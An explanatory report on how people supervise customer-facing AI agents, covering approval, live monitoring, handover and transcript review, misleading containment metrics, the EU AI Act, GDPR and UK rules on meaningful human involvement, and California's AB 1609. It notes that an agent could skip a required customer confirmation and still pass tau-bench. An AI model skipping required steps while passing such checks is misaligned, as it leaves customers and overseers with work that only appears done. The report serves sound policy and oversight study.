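# Human handover and supervision of customer-facing AI agents: what meaningful oversight requires

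## How people supervise AI agents that serve customers

A customer-facing AI agent is software that talks with a firm's customers directly and may also act for the firm, for example by issuing a refund or sending a replacement. Older chatbots followed a fixed script, whereas an agent uses a large language model to choose the next step, such as asking the customer a question, searching the firm's records or making a transaction. The company that develops the agent is its provider, and the business that uses it with its own customers is the deployer, though one company can be both.

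The deployer's employees may approve what the agent proposes, watch its conversations live, take over from it, or read the conversations later. These are all called human oversight, but they differ considerably in what an employee can notice and what she can still change.

### A missing parcel, from first message to closure

Suppose a customer tells an online retailer's AI agent that her parcel hasn't arrived, although the tracking page shows it as delivered on Tuesday. The agent must first establish who she is. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test that puts agents through simulated customer-service conversations, includes a full retail policy of the kind such an agent follows. The policy requires the agent to find the account by email address, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has given an account number. The agent then fetches the order through a tool, a small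 program that reads or changes the firm's records.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real counterpart to the parcel chat, the "Where is my card?" agent at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. Nubank put its company policy into the agent by turning the procedures it had written for human staff into ordered steps. The agent greets the customer, pulls the tracking data, compares the status with the expected delivery date, and asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether there is a concierge or whether it is a PO box. If the card still cannot be found, the agent offers to issue a new one to the same or another address.

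What the agent can do at that point depends on which actions the deployer has permitted. Under the policy in *τ-bench*, the agent can generally change an order only while it is pending or after delivery, and it must transfer a customer to a person if, and only if, it cannot handle the request within its permitted actions. It would therefore transfer a customer who wants a replacement for a parcel still in transit. The first version of Nubank's card agent could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer. Gupta and colleagues report that once a later version could reissue cards, the most common route to a solution no longer needed an employee.

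The *τ-bench* policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to a record and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. This protects the customer from changes she did not want, but it does little for the retailer, because nobody there has checked whether she is entitled to what she requested. The software may not enforce this step either. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could register a return without asking and still pass their test, which checks the final state of the database and whether the customer received the necessary information. Some actions are also hard to undo. Once the agent has changed the items in a pending order, it cannot change them again or cancel the order.

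Then the chat ends. The customer says thank you, or closes the window, or stops replying, or the agent passes her to an employee.

### Four points at which a person can enter

An employee can be required to approve an agent's action before it takes effect. For example, the agent may prepare a refund that is paid only once someone at the retailer approves it. That person is a human in the loop in the strict sense. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare her to a gate, because the process produces no effective output without her contribution. They compare a human on the loop to a switch, because she can redirect or stop a process that otherwise runs without her. The two roles can look almost identical on an employee's screen. If a refund waits until she releases it, she is in the loop, and the refund stays unpaid while she is away. If it goes out after ten minutes unless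 she blocks it, she is on the loop, and it is paid even if she is away.

A customer who types "yes" is also a gate by the same causal test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the distinction between user and overseer becomes less clear when agents ask their users for approval. The customer's approval is a weak check on a refund because the customer wants the money.

An employee can also take over during the chat. In a takeover, a supervisor monitors the agent as it works by itself, then steps in and finishes the conversation if it is going badly. Because supervisors can't watch every conversation, deployers usually add software that flags trouble, as Alibaba did in the Taobao experiment that Wang, Zhu and colleagues report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). Escalation is the decision that a person should deal with a conversation, and it can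 come from the supervisor, the software or the customer. Nubank's agent escalates when a request falls outside its routines, when it fails to retrieve the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its own answer; later versions also try to detect frustration. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) justifies such triggers on the grounds that continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency gains of automation.

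When a customer asks for a person, the AI agent transfers the conversation and its history to an employee, which is called a handover. Customers prefer "warm" transfers, in which the employee already knows the problem, and strongly dislike the more common "cold" ones, according to survey data in *Customer Service Operations* (2026). California's AB 1609 will require large companies to make a person available on request. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe handover poorly, because the employee was neither approving the agent's actions nor watching it before the transfer, and does the job herself afterward.

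People review transcripts after the conversation ends. At Nubank, three operations analysts labelled examples from real support conversations and wrote down their reasons, and the majority label was final. Gupta and colleagues used these labels to tune a second language model that grades conversations in bulk. When an evaluation shows a failure, such as an agent that skipped the address check, the team traces it to the responsible part of the instructions, changes that part and tests again. Baum and Laux class periodic review as a delayed form of being on the loop, which affects the system's future behaviour. It does not help the customer with the missing parcel unless someone also reopens her case.

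People in these positions see different things in the same conversation. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step. An employee who approves "send a replacement" may never see that the agent has filled in the customer's old address. People in different positions can also alert one another to problems. In the framework of *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), someone who handles a live case can report a risk she cannot fix herself to the people responsible for the whole system, so a takeover may lead to a corrected instruction later that week.

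Published sources use these terms more loosely. Gupta and colleagues call Nubank's arrangement human-in-the-loop, although the agent answers without approval and people take over when it transfers a chat. Wang and colleagues use the same phrase for supervisors who monitor the agent and take over, which is a human on the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends it to people who label data. A firm that advertises a human in the loop could mean any of these, so a buyer or regulator has to ask which actions, if any, need a person's approval.

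### What a containment rate leaves out

The invented retailer has 100,000 conversations a month over 360 opening hours, or about 278 an hour. Each lasts 8 minutes, close to the 462-second average for chats in the Taobao data, so about 37 are under way at any moment. One customer in ten asks for a person, which comes to 10,000 a month, or about 28 an hour. Two hundred conversations a month (0.2%) go seriously wrong. For example, the agent refunds the wrong order or rejects a claim that the retailer's policy allows.

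Managers often judge an agent by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person:

containment rate = 1 − (conversations that reach a person ÷ all conversations)

If the retailer hands over every customer who asks and nobody else, its containment rate is 90%. The agent may have solved the problem in 85,000 of the remaining 90,000 conversations, with 5,000 customers giving up, or in only 60,000, with 30,000 giving up. The rate is the same in both cases because the formula doesn't count solved problems. A retailer could also raise the rate by hiding the button that leads to a person. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, warns service managers against such "containment traps". In its survey, only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

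Vendors know that containment does not separate a satisfied customer from one who left in frustration, as Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* acknowledges. Fin, formerly Intercom, sells a customer-service agent and would like buyers to look at resolution instead, but its definition of resolution has much the same problem. Fin counts a conversation as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory, and also when she leaves without requesting further help, which it calls an "assumed resolution". Its documentation adds that she must not have asked for a human or typed a negative reply. So if the agent tells a customer to allow two more working days for her parcel, and she closes the window and disputes the payment with her bank, the conversation can count as resolved.

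Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* describes a more informative report, with separate counts for sessions that users resolved, escalated, abandoned or never really engaged in. Under a definition in other Microsoft documentation, a session counts as resolved if it reaches the end-of-conversation step and then times out, so even this report can count a user's silence as success.

The best measurements of how many customers silently give up come from text queues for human agents. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) looked for customers who wrote while waiting and then wrote nothing after an agent picked up. Across 17 companies, such customers made up between 3% and 70% of conversations, 22% on average. These figures are upper bounds, because some of the customers had received an answer and simply not replied. At one American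 telecommunications company, the researchers used the text of the conversations to sort the ambiguous cases and classified about half as people who had left, or 12.6% of all conversations. As far as Castellanos and colleagues know, every company assumes that the ambiguous customers were served. The same accounting problem applies to chats with an AI agent, although the percentages do not carry over because there may be no queue.

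Repeat contact is a better clue than silence to whether a customer's problem was solved. Among the Taobao chats, most of which were handled by people, 43% led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. A deployer that links conversations about the same issue can see that the customer with the parcel came back, but it still can't detect customers who gave up.

A low containment rate can be misleading too. Gupta and colleagues note that a firm can usually raise satisfaction with its agent by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers to people, but this lowers the self-service rate, their near-equivalent of containment. Part of the gain in satisfaction comes from leaving the agent with the easy cases. But both measures can rise together, as they did when Nubank's card agent gained a written routine, better tools and the power to reissue cards. Its best results were 37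 percentage points above the earlier system on a satisfaction survey and 29 points above it on self-service.

### The question in dispute

Most of the mistakes an agent can make in the retailer's chats are small and reversible. An agent that gives the wrong delivery date can correct it, and a second replacement sent by mistake costs the retailer the price of the goods. Serious failures are hard to find among so many conversations. If there are 200 in 100,000 conversations, an employee who picks transcripts at random will read 500, on average, for each one she finds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trade-off between two forms of oversight. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. Reviewing overall performance is manageable at high volume but reveals harm to individuals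 late. It proposes combining the two according to the stakes, with approval reserved for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

That is sensible, but it leaves open what oversight an ordinary chat about a parcel requires. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that most existing research concerns high-risk tasks, so it offers limited help here. The EU AI Act likewise requires effective human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score creditworthiness, and a question about a parcel carries much lower stakes. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer. Which of the four forms of involvement, if any, makes oversight meaningful when most errors are small and reversible but there are this many conversations?

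There are four main views on how people should supervise AI agents that serve customers. Some hold that the point at which a person steps in matters less than whether that person has the competence to recognise an error, the information to see it and the authority to change the outcome. Others hold that customers must be able to reach a human when they want one. A third group insists that someone must watch conversations live and be able to step in before harm is done. The most permissive view is that, for low-stakes service, a firm need only review transcripts afterwards and correct the problems it finds. All four face the objection that human oversight can give false assurance, because a firm can point to its supervisors to reassure customers and regulators even when those supervisors catch very little.

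## The view that overseers need competence, information and authority

On this view, an employee counts as an overseer only if she has the competence to recognise an error, the information that reveals it and the authority to change the outcome. Lawmakers and scholars developed this standard for high-risk systems, where a wrong decision can do lasting damage. The same reasoning applies to any kind of supervision, because an employee who lacks any one of the three cannot correct errors.

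Suppose the supervisors' screens reveal 60% of the retailer's 200 serious failures a month, the supervisors recognise 70% of the failures they can see, and they have permission to correct half of the ones they recognise. They then correct

200 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 42 failures.

These percentages are invented, but real ones would be multiplied together in the same way. If the retailer withdraws the permission, the result is zero, and neither better training nor more supervisors will raise it. The standard also protects the employee from being held responsible for harm they had no means to prevent, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns against.

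### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed legal version of the standard. The Act's version applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment and access to essential services until 2 December 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. Companies can therefore use it as a model for overseeing an ordinary support agent, but it is not a legal requirement for one.

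The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers must also enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

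The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. At the retailer, a supervisor would need to know that the agent can't cancel an order once it has changed the items. She would also need to notice when a courier's tracking feed has failed, since the agent may keep telling customers their parcels are on the way.

Article 14 requires the supervisor to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when she should reject it. The article does not require her to resist the bias successfully, and she can learn about it in training and still accept a wrong answer.

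The supervisor must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. For a credit score, this means knowing what the number measures. A chat message also needs interpretation, even when its wording is clear. "I've sent your replacement" could describe a completed order, a failed one, or a parcel on its way to the customer's old address. The supervisor can tell which only if her screen shows what the agent did in the firm's records.

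A supervisor must be able to decide against using the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These powers apply at different times. She can override a refund before the agent pays it, but to reverse it afterwards she needs a way to get the money back, and the retailer may not have one.

Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, through a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This goes further than overriding, which affects only one output. The safe state matters when an agent acts in several steps. If it is halted after cancelling a customer's original order but before creating the replacement, the customer is left with neither.

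How much oversight a firm must provide depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Article 14 requires more for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Support agents can warrant less oversight because of their low risk but more because of their autonomy. A chat about a parcel carries little risk, but an agent that issues refunds by itself has more autonomy than a credit-scoring system whose scores a loan officer reads before acting on them.

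There is little official guidance on the details. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding. They cover which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements themselves to later guidelines, so they do not specify, for example, how many hours of training an overseer needs to be competent.

### What the deployer has to supply

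A provider can build a stop button, but only the deployer, as the overseer's employer, can authorise her to use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers may organise their own resources as they choose to carry out the measures the provider has indicated.

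"Support" is easy to overlook in that list, and the Act does not define it. An employee may have completed the training and hold every permission, yet have no time to read the case and no colleague to ask. It is hard to see how that employee could provide effective oversight.

Article 26 also gives the firm duties that no supervisor could carry out alone. As the deployer, the firm must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Somebody in the firm therefore needs the authority to switch the agent off for every customer, and the supervisor who first sees the problem needs to know who that is.

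### When a person's involvement counts in data protection law

The AI Act covers the oversight of a system, while data protection law covers individual decisions about people. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are three exceptions, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains, and a firm that relies on one must still provide safeguards. Article 22 may not apply if a person takes part in the decision, so firms have an incentive to involve someone.

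The word "solely" leaves open how much the human reviewer has to do. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that a token gesture does not count. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaching Article 22, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's process automatically suspended drivers with low ratings or suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low, according to Mills & Reeve. Uber has appealed. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that the company called the fine disproportionate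 and said that people now take part in such decisions. Whether their involvement is enough depends on what they can do.

The UK has written the missing adjective into its statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act leaves "meaningful" to be worked out elsewhere, and the country's data protection regulator, the ICO, has proposed five criteria. In the draft guidance ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

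- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria every time she makes a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. She must also act before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data it will process does not count as human involvement.

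In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. Involvement is not meaningful in its other example, where a bank's software decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit and nobody looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result. A similar arrangement is common in customer service, where the AI agent refuses a request and an employee hears the complaint. The employee may correct the refusal, but the original decision was still solely automated. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's public sector, likewise separates two functions of human review, which can determine whether a decision is solely automated and can also be a duty under data protection law.

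California's privacy regulations include a similar test in their definition of automated decision-making technology. A business uses this technology when it relies on a system's output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

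The EU guidelines, the UK draft and the Californian regulations all require competence, information and authority in some form. The UK draft goes furthest on coverage and timing because it requires a person to review every decision before it takes effect. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not generally require a person to review each output, but they do require things that the data protection tests leave out, such as a means of stopping the system, so a deployer could satisfy one body of law and fail the other.

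The British criteria may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Why monitoring can protect better than approval

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a process and intervene in it in order to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. On their account, an employee who approves refunds is an overseer only when she also checks the process from outside, as a human on the loop. They disagree with the view that the safest arrangement is to have a person approve everything.

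Part of this is a matter of definition, and Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. The stronger argument is practical. An approver takes part in the process she is supposed to check, so she may come to see her job as keeping the refunds moving. Her familiarity with the work is useful, but it can make her less critical than an overseer needs to be. A monitor does not have to review every decision, so she can spend her time on the doubtful ones.

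Suppose one employee has eight hours to review 480 refunds that the agent wants to pay, ten of which are wrong. If she must approve each one, she has a minute per refund and perhaps catches three of the ten. Suppose instead that the software picks out 40 suspicious refunds, holds them until the end of the day, and pays them unless she blocks them. She then has 12 minutes for each and perhaps catches 90% of the wrong ones among them. Monitoring of this kind beats approval only if the 40 include at least four of the ten wrong refunds, because 4 × 0.9 is more than 3. The agent pays the other 440 with no human check, so the advantage depends on how well the software selects refunds for review.

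This is why Baum and Laux claim only that well-implemented monitoring may protect people better than a formal approval step. They also cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that automation often makes the remaining human work harder, because people must step in at the most difficult moments with less practice. A person monitoring a system also has to stay alert without the engagement of doing the task.

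Under data protection law, a firm might also have to choose between monitoring, which may find more mistakes, and approval, which takes its decisions outside the rules for solely automated ones. If the retailer's 480 refunds were decisions with serious effects on people, the 440 unseen ones would count as solely automated under the ICO's draft, even if the monitor caught twice as many errors as an approver would. The retailer could still lawfully use monitoring, but it would have to meet the conditions for automated decisions.

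In both arrangements, the overseer needs some independence from the AI agent. Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight requires being able to assess the system at least partly without relying on it. In a support centre, for example, an AI agent may write a summary for the employee who takes over. If the summary names the wrong parcel as missing, she will repeat the mistake unless she can check it against the full conversation and the order record.

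*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, defines oversight as a deliberate activity and counts it as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. It distinguishes three levels of ambition. The lowest is for people to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next is for them to detect its errors and decide whether to override them. The highest is for them to rely on the system when it is right and correct it when it is wrong, so that the combination can do better than either alone. A supervisor who interrupts many good conversations could reach the second level but not the third.

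The framework also breaks "information" into parts that can fail separately. Relevant signs must be available to the overseer, she must detect them, and she must interpret them correctly. A log entry that records the wrong address is available in principle, but useless if it sits in a system she never opens. To intervene, she must be able to act, which takes permissions, skill, an understanding of the situation and willingness, and the action must be feasible at that moment. The legal texts contain little about willingness, but an employee with full authority may still hold back if her bonus depends on how few conversations she takes over.

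No single overseer has to meet all these requirements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes at least three layers: people who correct individual outputs in real time, people who look for patterns and change the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. The paper also tries out its template for documenting such arrangements on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, two people formally shared the oversight, and each could assume the other was dealing with a problem.

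### Checking that oversight works

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training, whether she has learned about her tendency to trust the system too much, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and resemble existing audits, but every item can be true of a supervisor who never catches an error. Finding out whether she would press the stop button at the right time takes much longer than checking that there is one.

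The alternative is to measure what overseers do. Researchers could have them monitor a system for a set period and count how often they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This would provide direct evidence, but it requires money and people trained in experimental methods. The results may not apply in another workplace, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

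A test also needs a standard of correctness, and for some risks there isn't one. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Customer service is easier to test because the retailer's policy usually determines whether a refund was due. A tester can therefore prepare conversations with known errors and see which overseers spot them.

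Even then the retailer must decide what counts as success. Suppose it tests its supervisors on 50 conversations that contain serious errors, mixed with 950 sound ones. They intervene in 35 of the bad conversations (70%) and 95 of the sound ones (10%). In a real month with 200 serious failures among 100,000 conversations, the same rates would produce 140 useful interventions and 9,980 needless ones, about 71 for every failure caught. Whether that is good oversight depends on how much harm failures and needless interventions each do, and Article 14 doesn't quantify either.

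Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if a firm may justify its choice afterwards as the best possible option. A firm has less room to do this if it sets its target before the test, such as catching 80% of errors while interrupting no more than 2% of sound conversations.

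### A supervisor with six chats open

A supervisor at the retailer might watch six of the agent's conversations at once. Her screen shows the messages and a warning when a customer seems upset. She can take over any conversation and pay refunds of up to $100. She cannot see the changes the agent makes to orders, and only the technical team can switch the agent off. She has completed a course on the agent's limits and on automation bias.

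| What the standard requires | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|
| Understand the agent's limits | Yes, if the course is good and someone keeps it up to date |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, on paper |
| Have the relevant information | In part: she can read a false promise but cannot see a wrong address |
| Notice a fault | Doubtful, with six conversations moving at the same time |
| Override or reverse an action | Yes, if she acts in time and the case is worth no more than $100 |
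| Stop the system | Only in the six chats she is watching |
| Have the necessary support | Doubtful, unless she can reduce her load or call a colleague |
| Review every decision before it takes effect | No |

Failures are hard for her to notice mainly because she has little time. A conversation lasts eight minutes, so if she divides her attention equally, she has 80 seconds for each. She sees about 45 conversations an hour. At the retailer's rate of one serious failure in 500, she will see one roughly every 11 hours, and she must recognise it among several hundred conversations that were fine. The retailer has about 37 conversations under way at any moment, so it would need seven such supervisors to cover them all.

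Her authority also has gaps. If the agent starts giving every customer the wrong returns deadline, she can correct six conversations while the error continues in the other 31. She needs a quick way to reach the technical team, and that team needs someone who can stop the agent. If her manager judges the operation by its containment rate, every takeover counts against her.

The retailer could fix some of this cheaply by showing her the order record, raising her refund limit, and leaving takeovers out of her performance review. Giving her two chats to watch instead of six would be expensive, because the retailer would need 19 supervisors at a time. They would spend most of their day watching conversations in which nothing goes wrong, which is hard to justify if the typical mistake is a wrong delivery date.

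Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a way to reduce the load. Because neither approving every action nor reviewing overall patterns is enough, they propose that people also oversee agents in advance by setting rules, constraints and conditions for escalation, then inspect what happened and revise the rules. The retailer might let the agent refund up to $50 by itself, hold larger refunds for approval, and require a transfer whenever a customer reports an injury. The supervisor would then handle the cases that meet these conditions, and whoever writes the conditions would need much of the competence and authority.

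British regulators are moving in a similar direction on agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO told organisations in October 2026 that they should decide deliberately how much autonomy to give an agent, and set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. The ICO also suggested that each agent have a registered owner.

The ICO's draft accepts that when software applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop takes, the decision is the person's. A fixed 30-day limit on returns seems to qualify. But if the agent evaluates a customer's history and concludes that her claim looks fraudulent, the judgement is the system's, whoever wrote its instructions. If that judgement has serious consequences for her, human involvement is meaningful under the draft only if a person examines her case before the judgement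 takes effect.

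## The view that customers must be able to reach a person

Consumer groups, unions and some legislators argue that the customer usually knows an AI agent has failed her before any overseer does, so the essential safeguard is a working way to reach a person who can solve the problem.

Letting customers ask for a person looks attractive compared with relying on a supervisor who watches six chats at once. The customer follows a single conversation, and she knows things the retailer doesn't, such as whether her parcel has arrived. When she asks for a person, the retailer learns of a problem without having to search for it. Competence, information and authority no longer have to come from one overseer, because the customer supplies much of the information and the employee who answers supplies the rest. But reaching an employee is of little use if that employee can't change anything.

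California's AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, writes this view into legislation. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur wrote the bill, and District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored it. When Zbur introduced it, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) said people deserve access to human support "when it matters." In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), he complains of systems that misunderstand complex or sensitive problems, repeat scripted responses and disconnect calls. The union adds that failing to get through may harm customers' health or employment. It also wants to protect jobs, and most of the supporters listed in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) are unions.

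The legislative analyses rely heavily on surveys. In one by Ipsos, a polling company, 35% of respondents said that chatbots solve their problems effectively, 85% said they usually need a human, and 88% preferred to talk to one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. These figures show that people dislike chatbots in general, but not how often a chatbot has given a wrong answer to a customer who asks for a person, or whether the person would have given a better one.

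DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer association, called for a right to human review and supervision of contracts that AI systems make with consumers. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, responded to the European Commission's plans by arguing that existing law guarantees human oversight where automation is involved. That is only partly true, because the GDPR's safeguards for solely automated decisions will rarely help a customer stuck in a chat about a parcel.

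### What AB 1609 will require

The governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally that provide goods and services to customers. A customer is a person whose account address is in California, so the Act applies to an Ohio company of that size that sells to Californians. It also applies to companies that do not use AI. According to National Law Review, the rules apply across customer-service channels, including the telephone.

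A covered business must provide a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it offers customer service. It meets this duty if customers can ask through commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections or spoken requests. Customers do not have to try the chatbot first or explain why it failed.

Once she asks, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect her to a person within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment, within one business day, when a person will call or connect with her. The Act does not let her choose between them. On a plain reading, a retailer could comply by giving every customer an appointment for the next business day. If she writes at 4:50 on a Friday afternoon and the retailer is closed at weekends, the appointment can be on Monday afternoon.

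The business must also make a good-faith effort to limit waiting after the first connection, which matters when the first employee cannot help and transfers the customer to someone else. No single hold should exceed 15 minutes, and all holds, waits and escalation queues should total no more than an hour.

These duties have several limits:

- The business must offer the request feature only during its regular customer-service hours, which include ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven.
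- The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.
- Businesses subject to a state pharmacy rule on consulting patients may return a call within one business hour instead.
- No business has to open a channel that it did not already offer on 1 January 2027, although an online seller with a telephone service must post the number on its website.

The Act also prohibits a business from presenting its chatbot as a human and requires it to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

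A business meets the Act's "good faith" standard through its conduct, by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that are designed and intended to achieve compliance. A retailer that staffs its queue sensibly but still keeps a customer waiting for 20 minutes has therefore not necessarily broken the law. The Act also excuses a business for emergencies, power shutoffs, telecommunications outages and unforeseen circumstances beyond its control.

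The Act exempts some of the services that supporters cited when arguing for the bill. Zbur mentioned health care and utilities, but the Act does not apply to hospitals when they communicate about care, appointments or bills, or to telephone and water services that comply with the state's service rules. It also exempts consumer reporting agencies and lines reserved for business customers. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued before the final votes that an exemption for business customers should depend on the nature of the interaction instead of the channel, because an employee who uses a shared support line could otherwise bring a commercial contract under the Act.

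Only a public prosecutor can bring an action under the Act. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each subsequent one. National Law Review warns that customers may still use an alleged violation as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law.

The Act sets few requirements for the person who answers. Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the goal as timely access to "quality" customer service, but the standards concern only time. The Act defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the business, and doesn't require that person to have training, access to the order record or the authority to issue a refund. A business could meet the 15-minute limit with an employee who can only read out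 the help page that the AI agent already quoted. The one-hour limit on waiting gives the business some reason to have a more capable employee answer first, because an unhelpful first connection uses up time.

### From five minutes to fifteen

The first version of Zbur's bill, in January 2026, only declared an intention to legislate. Under the planned law, customers would be able to reach a person within five minutes, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. daily, and every large company that sells online would have a telephone line. The law would also include mechanisms to track whether companies complied.

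The version of 19 March made it mandatory for a business to connect the customer within five minutes. The business could not put a caller on hold for more than five minutes at once or ten in total. The bill still required a telephone line and added a complaints process, but it no longer contained the tracking mechanisms.

Zbur amended the bill on 14 April, two days before its first committee hearing. He extended the deadline from five minutes to 15 and the limit on total hold time from ten minutes to an hour, and businesses now had to make only a good-faith effort to meet them. Companies no longer had to create a telephone line or run the complaints process, and the bill no longer covered free services. The April text was stricter in one respect, because it penalised any violation rather than only a "pattern or practice" of violations, as the March text had.

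An amendment on 10 June halved the maximum penalty for a first violation to $5,000, defined good faith by what is commercially reasonable, and removed the Attorney General's power to write regulations. Under the amended text, an online business could offer an appointment instead of an immediate connection, but the appointment generally had to be within an hour of the request or of the start of the next business day. The 25 June version allowed a full business day and no longer required the business to tell customers how long they would wait, as the April text had.

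In June, the bill still required the request feature to be "simple, clear, and conspicuous", but after the last changes in August, the enacted text requires only that it be simple. A chat window that accepts a typed request for a person but has no visible button for making one would probably comply. The Senate passed the bill 29 to 9, and the Assembly agreed to the changes 58 to 18.

The appointment option probably weakened the bill more than the rise from five minutes to 15, although the rise received the attention. Under the March text, a customer with an urgent problem at nine in the morning could have reached a person by five past nine, whereas the Act lets the retailer ask her to wait until the next morning.

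### When the European right would arise

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, its rules on human contact address the problem that customer support often consists only of automated chatbots.

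The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let consumers demand human customer service when a problem arises in an ongoing contract and other means are not effective, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* similarly describes an option for existing customers who cannot find a solution. The right would not cover people who are still deciding whether to buy, or customers whose problem the chatbot can solve.

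The second condition could cause disputes. Suppose the agent tells the customer that her parcel will arrive in two days. The retailer may consider this an effective answer, but the customer, who has already heard it twice, may not. Under AB 1609, her request for a person is enough, so nobody has to settle the disagreement. The California Chamber of Commerce had asked for a condition much like the European one, but the legislature left it out.

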